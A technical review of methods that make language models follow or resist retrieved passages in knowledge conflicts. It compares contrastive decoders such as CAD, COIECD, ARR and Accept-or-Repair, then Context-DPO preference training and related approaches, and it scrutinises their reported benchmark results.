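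They attribute the early stopping to a strong tendency in Qwen's memory to stop, but this doesn't fit their formula, because extrapolation divides by p_pri and would work against such a tendency. Under the formula, answers get shorter when the passage raises the probability of stopping more than that of continuing.

### TriState-Bench

To measure these effects, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench, which first tests what each model knows. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and wrote three versions of the question for each fact. A model knows a fact if it gets all three right without a passage, and lacks it if it gets all three wrong. They discard the rest. Each fact also comes with a true passage and a false one, which gives three test states of 400 questions each:

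- Correction: the model's memory is wrong and the passage is true.
- Resistance: the model's memory is right and the passage is false.
- Agreement: the model's memory and the passage are both right.

This is stricter than the conflict labels in the original COIECD experiments, which relied on a single question. But it has the same weakness, because a model that fails all three questions may never have learned the fact.

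The table gives exact match for Llama3-8B. Ordinary decoding here means always picking the most probable token.

| Decoder | Correction (%) | Resistance (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 2.00 | 91.50 | 91.00 |
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 59.50 | 4.50 | 64.75 |
| CAD, alpha = 1 | 21.75 | 0.75 | 21.25 |
| COIECD, alpha = 1, lambda = 0.25 | 30.25 | 1.75 | 35.00 |
| Fixed tau = 0.75 | 70.50 | 17.75 | 81.75 |

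COIECD scores lowest on resistance, at 1.75%, but the decoder causes little of this failure. With ordinary decoding, adding the false passage already lowers the model's score from 91.50% to 4.50%, and COIECD lowers it by only another 2.75 points. It is also debatable whether this is a failure, because the model was prompted to answer "using only the references". A perfectly context-faithful model would score zero on resistance, and the same replies would count as successes on NQ-Swap.

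COIECD does the most harm when the passage is true. It lost 29 points on correction, the situation contrastive decoding is meant for, and 30 points on agreement, where there was nothing to fix. The other three models also lost points in both situations, but fewer. On agreement, Qwen2.5-7B lost 29 points with COIECD, and Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B lost about 10 each.

Much of Llama3-8B's loss probably comes from answers that run on too long. In the last row of the table, lowering tau from 1 to 0.75 raises the score on correction questions from 59.50% to 70.50%. A lower tau gives the passage less weight, and the model's memory is wrong on these questions, so by the log-odds formula the change can't help the model choose the right answer over the remembered one. The model probably gives the same answers but stops before adding extra text, which exact match rewards. If so, a good part of what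 COIECD loses at tau = 2 would be correct answers followed by unwanted text. That is still a fault in a system that should return a name or a date, but it is less serious than giving the wrong name.

### Misleading passages that don't state a false answer

TriState-Bench is a weak test of how much harm contrastive decoding can do on bad passages, because its false passages are so explicit that ordinary decoding already gets almost every answer wrong. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) uses subtler distractor passages, which mention a plausible wrong detail without giving it as the answer. For example, when the question is when the United States normalized relations with China (1 January 1979), the passage refers to a major announcement in 1978.

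Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 60.4% of these questions right without a passage, 36.2% with the distractor, and 11.4% with the distractor and CAD. So CAD lowered accuracy about as much as the distractor itself did. The wording of the answers doesn't explain this, since CAD still lowered accuracy by 19 points when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by meaning. CAD also lowered exact match from 77.6% to 60.4% on passages that restated the true answer. In one example, the passage gave Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore, and the model gave the same answer from memory, but with CAD it answered Richard Harris, who was the first. Tao and Agrawal did not test COIECD, but it applies CAD's rule in the kind of case where the possible answers are close rivals, such as two neighbouring years.

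### Choosing the direction of the contrast

If a fixed tau can't suit both true and false passages, a decoder could choose tau token by token. Jiang and colleagues' Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR) compares the highest probability in p_ctx with the highest in p_pri. If the model is more confident with the passage, ARR sets tau = 1 + s and moves further towards the passage. Otherwise it sets tau = 1 − s and moves back towards memory. The step s is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which AdaCAD also uses.

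In the first Washington example, the top probability falls from 0.80 without the passage to 0.60 with it, so ARR moves back towards memory. If we treat all other tokens as one, s is about 0.34 and tau about 0.66. This is below the crossing point of 0.84, and "Washington" wins by about 2 to 1. But ARR uses confidence as a stand-in for truth, and a well-written false passage can make the model very confident. If the passage had raised Adams to 0.90, the model would have been more confident with the passage than without it, and ARR would have pushed it further towards the false answer.

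ARR raised resistance from between 1% and 5.25% under ordinary decoding to 33.25% on Llama3-8B, 22.50% on Mistral-7B, 17.00% on Llama2-13B and 15.75% on Qwen2.5-7B. This is a large improvement, but the same models answer 72% to 94% of these questions correctly without a passage, so the false passage still misleads them most of the time.

Jiang and colleagues state that ARR achieves this without a loss on correction or agreement, but that is only roughly right. On Llama3-8B, ARR scored 75.00% on correction and 76.75% on agreement, well above ordinary decoding, though the result for tau = 0.75 suggests that some of the gain came from better stopping. On the other three models, it lost 2 to 4 points on correction. On Natural Questions, where the passages are true, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.35% to 48.38%. The trade-off was worst on the chat version of Llama2-13B, which gained 10.5 points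 on resistance but lost 17.8 on correction.

ARR also differs from the other methods here in its goal, which is to give the true answer when the passage is false, even if the prompt says to use only the passage. For someone who wants a model to report what a contract or a news article states, ARR's resistance score counts against it.

Tao and Agrawal's own decoder, NWCAD, makes a similar choice between the two sources. It copies the prediction from memory when that prediction is confident and close to the one made with the passage. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the passage, and it applies contrast only if that prediction does not clearly favour one token. In their tests, NWCAD used contrast for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing it barely changed the results. This makes NWCAD safe but weak when the passage conflicts with memory. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, it gained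 0.3 points on counterfactual passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

### A milder result on six instruction-tuned models

Lee and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models: Qwen3 in four sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The counterfactual passages came from NQ-Swap and FaithEval, and a response scored points for giving the passage's false answer. The ordinary passages came from SQuAD, HotpotQA (whose questions combine several paragraphs) and the unaltered versions of the NQ-Swap passages. They scored free-form answers by F1 and multiple-choice answers by accuracy. The baseline was plain sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. It scored 60.3 on counterfactual passages and 74.7 on ordinary ones.

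They tried several settings of each method on separate development questions and used the one with the best average gain for the main comparison. The table shows the changes on the test questions, including those for some settings they did not choose.

| Method | Counterfactual passages (points) | Ordinary passages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CAD, alpha = 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
| CAD, alpha = 1 (chosen) | +7.8 | −2.1 |
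| CAD, alpha = 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 |
| COIECD, alpha = 1, lambda = 0.25 | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| COIECD, alpha = 2, lambda = 0.25 (chosen) | +7.7 | −1.9 |
| Stricter prompt, no contrast | +2.2 | 0.0 |

COIECD's headline result, a gain of 7.7 and a loss of 1.9, comes from alpha = 2, twice the strength its designers recommend. At that setting the rule for unflagged tokens becomes 2 log p_ctx − log p_pri, which is CAD at alpha = 1, and flagged tokens get a still stronger contrast. In the power family, COIECD now switches between 2 and 3 instead of between 1 and 2, so its conflict test no longer exempts any token from the contrast. Its results are within 0.2 points of CAD's in both columns. The comparison therefore reveals little about COIECD's distinctive idea of exempting tokens that show no conflict.

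At the recommended alpha = 1, the test for conflict prevents any loss on ordinary passages, as intended, but the gain on counterfactual passages shrinks to 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues' stricter prompt, which tells the model to use only the passage even if it contradicts the model's prior knowledge, gained 2.2 points. CAD at half strength seems better than either, with three times the gain and almost no loss.

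They repeated the comparison on ConFiQA, with the settings they had already chosen. Averaged over its three subsets, F1 was 63.1 with plain sampling and 66.7 with COIECD at alpha = 2. The stricter prompt also scored 66.7, and unlike COIECD it did not lower the score on the ordinary passages in this second round of tests. (These figures are not comparable with the context-answer rates given earlier for ConFiQA, because Lee and colleagues asked for answers of a few words and scored them by F1.)

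### Why the two studies disagree

Contrast strength can't explain why Jiang and colleagues found so much more harm than Lee and colleagues did. Jiang and colleagues kept COIECD at alpha = 1, while Lee and colleagues tuned it to a stronger setting, which should do more harm. Both used alpha = 1 for CAD. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, CAD cut Llama3-8B's exact match on Natural Questions from 31.61% to 14.76%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it lowered F1 only from 76.0 to 72.5 on the unaltered NQ-Swap passages, which also come from Natural Questions.

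How much contrastive decoding hurts depends heavily on the type of model. Jiang and colleagues' main results are for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to answer requests. They also tested instruction-tuned versions. COIECD lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's scores by 2.25 points on correction and 4 on agreement, compared with about 30 on each for the base model. On Natural Questions, it raised the score by 1.85 points. Instruction tuning teaches a model to give an answer and stop, which would leave contrastive decoding less room to distort the answer's length. But on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, COIECD still lowered the same model's score from 37.00% to 26.10%.

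COIECD's losses are still large when answers are scored by F1 instead of exact match. For the base Llama3-8B, they shrink from 29 points on correction and 30 on agreement to about 23 on each. F1 is also low when an answer runs on well past the reference. If the reference is "Sudan" and the response is the full 18-word sentence about its pyramids, F1 is only about 12% (articles are not counted).

The way a study prompts for answers and cuts them off may matter more. Lee and colleagues told the model to reply with a few words at most and scored only the first line, while Jiang and colleagues' prompt doesn't ask for a short answer. An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They used the same base model (Llama3-8B), COIECD settings and metric (exact match) as Jiang and colleagues, but COIECD lowered the Natural Questions score by 1.3 points (from 44.63% to 43.36%)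 in their test and by 9.4 points in Jiang and colleagues'. Ordinary decoding also scored lower in the later test, by 13 points on Natural Questions and 31 on TriviaQA, so something about the prompts, passages or scoring must have differed, but the published figures don't show which.

Lee and colleagues' average also looks mild because of the model families it covers. When they tried two further instruction-tuned models, COIECD lowered the combined score, averaged over counterfactual and ordinary passages, from 68.6 to 60.0 for OLMo-2-13B and from 67.9 to 64.6 for Yi-1.5-9B. A team that wants to use contrastive decoding should test it on its own model and prompt, because its results can differ widely from a published average.

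### Which answers contrast breaks

The average loss of 1.9 points is the net result of many changes in both directions. On ordinary passages, COIECD introduced errors in 11.9% of the answers that plain decoding got right, but made up for most of this by correcting other answers. Random variation explains only a small part of these errors, since drawing a second sample with plain decoding introduced errors in only 2.7%.

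The losses fell on answers that already appeared in the passage. On ordinary passages, about 84% of answers from plain sampling appeared there. CAD changed 18.5% of these, and in 41% of the changes the new answer was not in the passage. According to one passage, the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had won 111 games in a row. Plain sampling gave the answer "111", but CAD gave "two", the number of record streaks mentioned in the passage.

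COIECD also did more damage when the model's memory favored the same answer as the passage. It lowered F1 by 2.9 points on supported answers that the model would hardly ever give without the passage, and by 7.0 points on those it gave a probability of at least one half from memory alone. This is expected from the formula, because extrapolation divides by p_pri and so penalizes answers the model already considers likely, even when the passage confirms them.

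### Keeping the answers that the passage supports

Lee and colleagues' remedy, Accept-or-Repair (AoR), leaves supported answers alone. It works on whole answers instead of tokens:

1. The model answers normally. If the answer appears word for word in the passage, AoR returns it.
2. If not, the model answers again without the passage. AoR uses this memory answer only to screen replacements.
3. CAD generates a replacement, and AoR returns it if it appears in the passage.
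4. If CAD's answer fails, AoR tries once more with a decoder that contrasts the normal prompt with one that says to ignore the passage.

If neither replacement appears in the passage, AoR uses the first one that doesn't repeat a rejected memory answer. On multiple-choice questions, it checks the text of the options and blocks the letter of the memory answer if the passage matches another option better. Lee and colleagues call this the memory veto.

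AoR gained 12.5 points on counterfactual passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, more than any other method tested. On ordinary passages, it replaced only 4 of 24,639 correct answers with wrong ones, and in those four the correct answer appeared only inside a longer word, such as "Ghana" in "Ghanaian". The acceptance step, which allows only unsupported answers to be replaced, also works with other decoders. Adding it to COIECD raised the score on ordinary passages from 72.8 to 76.1, above plain sampling, and kept the whole gain on counterfactual ones.

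The 12.5-point gain overstates the benefit of better decoding. AoR gained 8.3 points on NQ-Swap and 16.8 on FaithEval, where the questions are multiple-choice. Adding the memory veto to plain sampling, without contrast, raised FaithEval accuracy by 10.9 points, so ruling out the remembered option is enough to get about two thirds of the FaithEval gain.

The gain on ordinary passages may come mostly from matching the wording of the reference answers. AoR favors answers copied from the passage, and the reference answers in these datasets are usually phrases from it. When Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B judge answers by meaning, the gain fell from 2.3 points to 0.3. The averages they report for a second judge, Gemma-4-31B, imply a loss of about 0.3 points. AoR still did better than COIECD, which lost 3.5 points when Qwen was the judge. But the evidence supports the claim that AoR does no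 harm on ordinary passages better than the claim that it improves answers.

The check also benefits from how NQ-Swap was built. The altered passages no longer contain the original answer, so a remembered answer almost never passes. The check caught 99.5% of such answers, compared with about 55% when Lee and colleagues asked the model to check its own answer. But a real article about a change of chief executive would often name the predecessor too, and AoR would then accept the outdated name. Lee and colleagues did not test real updates like this, though AoR still scored highest on ordinary passages that happened to contain a wrong answer from memory.

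Longer answers are harder to check. For one-sentence answers, Lee and colleagues relaxed the test to require only that every content word in the answer appear somewhere in the passage or the question. AoR then gained 8.4 points on NQ-Swap and 0.7 on ordinary passages. This test can accept a false claim made from words in the passage, and it rejects a correct paraphrase that uses other words. Lee and colleagues did not test summaries or answers of several sentences, which they acknowledge would need a different check.

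AoR offers no protection against a false passage. One NQ-Swap passage dates Ireland's secession from the United Kingdom to 1971. The model first answered 1922, and AoR replaced this with 1971 because only 1971 was in the text. For the passage about John Adams, AoR would likewise accept "Adams" and reject "Washington", while ARR would try to do the reverse.

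## How Context-DPO trains a preference for the passage

Contrastive decoding corrects the scores at every token, which takes a second run of the model each time. Preference tuning instead changes the weights once, and the model then generates answers as usual. In December 2024, Bi and colleagues introduced Context-DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that follows the passage and one that follows the model's stored knowledge. After training, the models followed altered passages far more often. But the response that follows the passage is preferred in every pair, so the training data contains no examples of a passage that the model should set aside.

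### Building the preference pairs

The preference pairs come from ConFiQA, the benchmark of altered passages that Bi and colleagues built from Wikidata. Each prompt contains an altered passage and its question. One question asks for the currency of the country that the Indian film *Gully Boy* comes from. The preferred response, which Bi and colleagues call faithful, follows the altered passage and states that the film originated from the United States, where the currency is the dollar. The rejected response, which they call stubborn, states that the film originated from India, where the currency is the rupee.

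A script writes both responses by turning each fact in the chain into a sentence with a fixed template, such as "X originated from Y", and joining the sentences so that they lead to the answer. The two responses therefore have the same form and differ only in the names. Nobody has to judge the pairs, and there are few differences of style for the model to learn instead of the intended difference. The drawback is that the model trains on sentences it did not write. In practice it may reject a passage in ways that the stubborn responses don't include, such as replying that the passage is mistaken.

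### The DPO loss, term by term

Context-DPO uses direct preference optimization (DPO) without modification. The older way to train on preferences is to fit a separate reward model that predicts which response people would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. For a faithful response F and a stubborn response S, the loss is

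loss = −log σ(beta × (G_F − G_S))

G_F = log π(F) − log π_ref(F)

G_S = log π(S) − log π_ref(S)

π(F) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole faithful response, given the passage and the question. Its logarithm is the sum of log p_ctx over the tokens of the response. π_ref(F) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. G_F therefore measures how much more likely training has made the faithful response, and G_S does the same for the stubborn one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the constant beta scales it first.

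Here is an example with invented log-probabilities and beta = 0.1.

| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −20 | −15 | +5 |
| Stubborn | −12 | −18 | −6 |

Before training, both gains are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. After training, the gains differ by 11. Multiplying this difference by beta gives 1.1, σ(1.1) is 0.75, and the loss is 0.29. The reference model assigned the stubborn response about 3,000 times the probability of the faithful one, since exp(8) ≈ 3,000. The trained model assigns the faithful response about 20 times the probability of the stubborn one.

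A falling loss doesn't guarantee that the preference has flipped. In this example, the two responses become equally likely only when the gains differ by 8, at a loss of 0.37. At a loss of 0.5, the model would have improved on the pair but would still assign the stubborn response a higher probability.

Beta controls how far training pushes the model from its starting point. Each pair pushes with a strength proportional to beta × (1 − σ), where σ is the value inside the logarithm. This push weakens as the gains move apart, from half of beta at the start to a quarter of beta in the example. If beta were 0.5, a difference of 11 would bring the loss down to 0.004, and the pair would have almost no further effect. With a small beta, the pair continues to affect training for longer.

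The loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, so training can also lower it by suppressing the stubborn response alone. If the faithful response stays at −20 and the stubborn one falls to −23, the loss is again 0.29. The loss is the same even if the faithful response becomes less likely, at −22, and the stubborn one falls to −25. Probability taken from the stubborn response can then go to any other text, including a vague or wrong answer. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) examines how rejected responses contribute to such failures and proposes a modified loss. Its experiments follow the common practice of fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses before preference training.

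### Results on ConFiQA

Bi and colleagues compared Context-DPO with the opinion-and-instruction prompt and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains the model to reproduce the faithful responses and never shows it the stubborn ones. The table gives Pc, the strict context-answer rate, in percent.

| Model | Subset | Untreated | Prompt | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | QA | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
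| Llama-2-7B | MR | 45.4 | 52.0 | 46.7 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | MC | 38.8 | 50.7 | 39.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | QA | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | MR | 30.6 | 24.0 | 32.7 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | MC | 21.7 | 13.0 | 23.5 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | QA | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MR | 21.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 48.7 |
| Mistral-7B | MC | 14.1 | 26.7 | 13.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | QA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |
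| Qwen2-7B | MR | 21.7 | 43.3 | 21.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | MC | 10.0 | 31.0 | 11.5 | 54.9 |

Context-DPO has the highest score in every row. On single-fact questions it nearly doubled Llama-3-8B's score, from 35.8% to 69.7%. The model's memory-answer rate on these questions fell by a similar amount, from 44.3% to 12.7%. Answers from the passage mostly replaced the lost memory answers, so training evidently did more than suppress the stubborn response.

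The advertised improvements of 35% to 280% are relative. Bi and colleagues divide the gain on each subset by the untreated score and average the three results. Qwen2-7B's 280% owes much to the MC subset, where the untreated score was only 10.0%. In percentage points, the average gain ranges from 18 for Llama-2-7B to 45 for Qwen2-7B. (The 78% reported for Llama-3-8B seems to be an error in the method's disfavor, since the same calculation on the published scores gives nearly 100%.)

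Training's advantage over a better prompt varies by model. For Llama-2-7B on the multi-hop subsets, rewording the prompt works almost as well as training, scoring 52.0% against 54.3% on MR and 50.7% against 52.7% on MC. The published scores for the prompt and for the trained Llama-2-7B are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 questions per subset. If so, the difference on MC is six questions and could easily be chance. Training is clearly better for Llama-3-8B, whose score fell with the prompt. The comparison does not include a trained model that also receives the prompt, although the two could be combined.

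SFT changed each of the twelve scores by at most 2.1 points, and Bi and colleagues conclude that it fails to generalize the aim of following the context. The DPO formula suggests one reason why training on pairs of responses might work better. If both responses begin "Kyiv is located in the continent of", those words have the same probability in each and cancel in the loss, which leaves the choice between "South America" and "Europe". In SFT the shared words don't cancel, so much of the training goes toward the wording of the templates.

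Even so, training on the faithful responses should have had some visible effect on questions from the same benchmark. It had almost none, which suggests that this SFT run was too weak. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) got much better results from SFT in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, where they trained models to resist misleading hints, such as a wrong answer key. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions with such hints from 62.5% to 81.0%, while DPO on misleading prompts alone reached 80.5%. There is therefore much stronger evidence that DPO improves on an untreated model than that it improves on well-tuned SFT.

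### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

ConFiQA can't show whether the models learned to follow passages in general, because the training pairs and the test questions come from the same pipeline. The questions draw on about 5,000 entities and 41 types of relation, so even a new test question will usually resemble many training examples. The editing script also left the same kinds of errors in the altered passages, so a model could learn to answer with the name that fits badly in the passage.

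Bi and colleagues ran one test on Natural Questions passages altered by the method of Longpre and colleagues, and another on MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions in which the prompt states one changed fact. One of its worked examples states that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada and asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen. The right answer is Ottawa, which the changed fact does not mention. The table gives the context-answer rate (Ps) on Natural Questions and accuracy on MQuAKE with five worked examples in the prompt, in percent.

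| Model | Natural Questions, untreated | Natural Questions, prompt | Natural Questions, Context-DPO | MQuAKE, untreated | MQuAKE, Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 77.8 | 88.9 | 74.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.7 | 87.4 | 98.4 | 67.9 | 82.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5 | 85.0 | 94.7 | 58.4 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 87.0 | 92.5 | 71.3 | 81.8 |

The Natural Questions result is good evidence that the training taught the model more than ConFiQA's templates, because people wrote the questions and the passages are edited Wikipedia text. But the prompt alone produces most of the improvement over the untreated model, and training adds another 5 to 11 points. These passages also contain a substituted name that may fit badly, so the result doesn't rule out the shortcut.

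Unlike ConFiQA's single-fact questions, MQuAKE requires the model to accept a changed fact and then use its memory for the rest of the chain, for instance to get from Canada to Ottawa. The gains of 6 to 24 points suggest that training did not stop the model from using its memory. Bi and colleagues also used 2,000 MQuAKE questions to examine the token that distinguishes the two answers, such as "Kingdom" when the alternatives are "United Kingdom" and "United States". The average score of the token that fits the changed fact rose by 16.8 to 21.0 points across the four models, which is further evidence that training did more than suppress the model's memory. Their description of MQuAKE as a test of following instructions is too broad, because the model only has to accept a stated fact.

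The Context-DPO paper checks whether the training did damage by using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that the models answer without a passage. On the benchmark's first multiple-choice score, Mistral-7B fell from 54.69% to 52.67% and Llama-2-7B from 32.90% to 31.72%, while Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B gained less than a point. These changes are small, so the training left the models about as truthful as before when nothing in the prompt misleads them. The test doesn't measure how they treat a bad passage.

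### What the pairs leave out

DPO trains a model to prefer whichever kind of response its preference pairs favor. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* tracked models through the stages of ordinary post-training and found that DPO was the largest cause of their growing unfaithfulness to the task, although SFT alone produced 40% to 45% of the final gap in a controlled run. The paper attributes the effect to the preference data, not the algorithm. Context-DPO uses the same algorithm with pairs that favor answers that follow the passage.

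A model can get every Context-DPO pair right with a simple rule, which is to answer with the name in the passage that fits the question. Every training passage is about the question's subject and contains the answer, and no pair rewards "I don't know". ConFiQA's passages also contain irrelevant sentences, so the model gets some practice at finding the right one.

A model that repeats a false passage makes a mistake only if the user wants the truth. But even a context-faithful model should not take an answer from a passage that does not contain one.

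The pairs also include no prompts without a passage. A model could therefore lower the loss by becoming less likely to name India as the home of *Gully Boy* even when no passage is given, which would damage its memory instead of teaching it to defer to the text. TruthfulQA does not cover such facts, but asking the trained model ConFiQA's questions without their passages would test for this directly. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) found a related problem in models that answer questions about images, whose preference for the better response often barely depended on how much context they received. Its remedy adds a loss term that rewards a larger difference between the preference under full context and under degraded context. A version for knowledge conflicts would need the preference to reverse when the passage is removed.

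No one seems to have published a test of Context-DPO's own models on irrelevant or insufficient passages, or on false passages when the prompt asks for the truth. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively validated the method in typical retrieval settings. Jiang and colleagues measured resistance to false passages only for decoding methods. The best available evidence comes from models that other researchers trained on similarly one-sided data.

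### What one-sided training does to other models

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested what happens when training contains only passages with an answer. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, which takes some of its passages from ConFiQA, pairs each question with two versions of a passage, one that contains the answer and one with the key information removed. A faithful model answers in the first case and says "I don't know" in the second. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an answer to 48.7% of the questions whose passages lacked the key information.

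Zhang and colleagues trained models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When every training passage contained the answer, both Llama models in the experiment then answered 100% of the questions with insufficient passages. Context-DPO may also make models answer when the passage is insufficient, but the effect is probably smaller. Zhang and colleagues' reward penalized "I don't know" whenever the passage was sufficient, whereas Context-DPO's rejected responses never abstain, so Context-DPO puts less direct pressure on a model to answer everything.

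Adding examples of abstention isn't enough if they come from a different source than the examples with answers. In one run, the sufficient passages came from multi-hop datasets and the insufficient ones from SQuAD, a single-hop dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apparently learned to recognize the dataset, because it answered 63.4% of the multi-hop questions that it should have declined and declined 61.7% of the SQuAD questions that it should have answered. Training on both a sufficient and an insufficient version of the passage for each question reduced these error rates to 18.1% and 7.7%.

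Training on matched pairs also made the model more faithful to altered passages, even though the training data contained none. On questions from ConFiQA with altered passages, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 47.0%, while the share of insufficient passages that drew an answer fell from 47.0% to 12.3%. So a model can become more faithful in a conflict and better at declining at the same time. (Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so these accuracies are not comparable with Pc.)

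Sun and colleagues used DPO to train the opposite preference to Context-DPO's, favoring the true answer over one that follows a misleading hint. When the training pairs contained only misleading hints, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on questions with correct hints dropped from 78.5% to 56.4%, apparently because the model had learned to discount hints in general. With the same training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell only 2.7 points, from 98.1% to 95.4%, so the size of the drop depends on the model. Each result comes from a single training run.

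Their own method, SCOPE, uses the same pairs of responses but places them in four kinds of prompt in equal numbers: no hint, a misleading one, a correct one and an irrelevant one. With this mixture, Llama-3.2-3B scored 80.0% with correct hints and resisted misleading ones almost as well as after one-sided training (63.1% against 63.3%). The true answer is preferred in all four conditions, so a model could satisfy every pair by ignoring the hints. But the trained model still used them, scoring 8 points higher with a correct hint than with none. SCOPE trains a model to give true answers. Training it to report a document's claims would require different preferred responses, but balancing the prompts matters for that aim too.

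In Context-DPO's training pairs, the response that follows the passage is always preferred. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) comes closest to reproducing this setup. It trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a cue that marked the correct option, and the preferred response was always the correct letter. When the cue later marked a wrong option, that option got the highest score in 61.9% of cases at beta = 0.1 and in 80.9% at beta = 0.05. The formula predicts this increase, because a smaller beta lets training move the model further. The experiment measured the scores of the option letters because the trained models did not reach a final answer within the short test responses. Training on only correct labels still taught the model to trust the cue when it should have checked the question.

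Training can also reduce the harm from irrelevant passages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on the base model of that name, found that adding documents without the answer lowered the model's accuracy on factual questions by 30% to 40% compared with giving it no documents. Training on questions with irrelevant context cut the loss to 10%. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested SFT on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty contexts. This training brought Qwen2.5-7B up to the level of the 32B model with no technique applied on Natural Questions. But with most of the seven techniques they compared, which did not include DPO, models struggled to handle relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages equally well.

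### Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

Later work has also replaced the fixed pairs with other training signals. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward a response according to how much its probability depends on the document that supports it. The prompt contains several retrieved documents, and labels identify the supporting ones. For each response the model samples, they compute

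E = log P(response | all documents) − log P(response | all documents except the key one)

where the key document is the supporting document whose removal lowers the probability most. If E exceeds a threshold, the reward is E / √T, where T is the number of tokens in the response. Otherwise the reward is zero.

E closely resembles the quantity that contrastive decoders use, log p_ctx − log p_pri, summed over a whole response. However, the second prompt for E still contains the other documents. CTRL-RAG also differs from these decoders by using E to train the model, with GRPO, so the trained model needs no second run when it answers.

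Suppose a response of 25 tokens has a log-probability of −10 with all the documents and −30 without the key one. E is then 20 and the reward is 4. If the model already knew the answer, removing the document might lower the log-probability only to −12. E would then be 2, which may be below the threshold, so the response may get no reward even though the document supports the answer. Contrastive decoding is also biased against answers that the model already knows and the passage supports.

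Dividing by √T let responses grow at first and then settle at a stable length. Without a correction for length, the model learned to write long, repetitive text until it hit the limit, because each extra token drawn from the documents increased E. Dividing by T instead held the length fixed and slowed learning.

A response can depend heavily on a document and still be wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore also tested a hybrid reward, which scales the contrastive reward to a range of 0 to 1 and sets it to zero unless the response contains the reference answer. The table shows percent accuracy on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to keep models from answering from memory. All the models went through supervised fine-tuning first.

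| Model | SFT only | Correctness reward | Contrastive reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 84.5 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 73.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

In Tan and colleagues' table, the contrastive reward gained between 0 and 3.6 points over a plain reward for correct answers. This contradicts their statement that it beats its counterparts by more than 3 points in every comparison on this benchmark. The hybrid beat the correctness reward in all four rows, by 1.0 to 3.0 points, so the contrastive signal helps modestly.

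They also measured accuracy without documents, a check that Context-DPO lacks. This accuracy stayed roughly stable during training, while the advantage from having documents grew by 6 points. The model learned to use documents better without any sign of forgetting what it knew. Training on several documents at once also teaches it to pick out the useful one.

CTRL-RAG does not solve the problem of false documents. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can penalize a model for a correct answer that contradicts an erroneous document. Their training data, like Bi and colleagues', always include a document that supports the answer, so the model gets no practice in declining to answer. The method also takes more compute to train, because each sampled response requires additional runs of the model with documents removed.

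### A larger set of altered passages

In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) created more training data from 174,640 questions in SQuAD and TriviaQA. When the answer to a question was a named entity, they replaced it throughout the passage with another entity of the same type. This produced 99,094 altered items, over five times as many as ConFiQA has. Most of the rejected questions had answers that were not named entities, such as descriptive phrases.

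Ju and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the dataset, so its value is unknown. They report that a random sample of 200 items passed all their automated checks, but these test things like whether the new name appears in the passage and the old one is gone, not whether the text makes sense. In one passage, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another example, the dataset marks Sri Lanka as the faithful answer to a question about the rufiyaa, but the printed excerpt of the altered passage still names the Maldives. This may be a misprint. If the dataset itself is wrong, the sample would not have revealed it, because it included only items from SQuAD and this one comes from TriviaQA.

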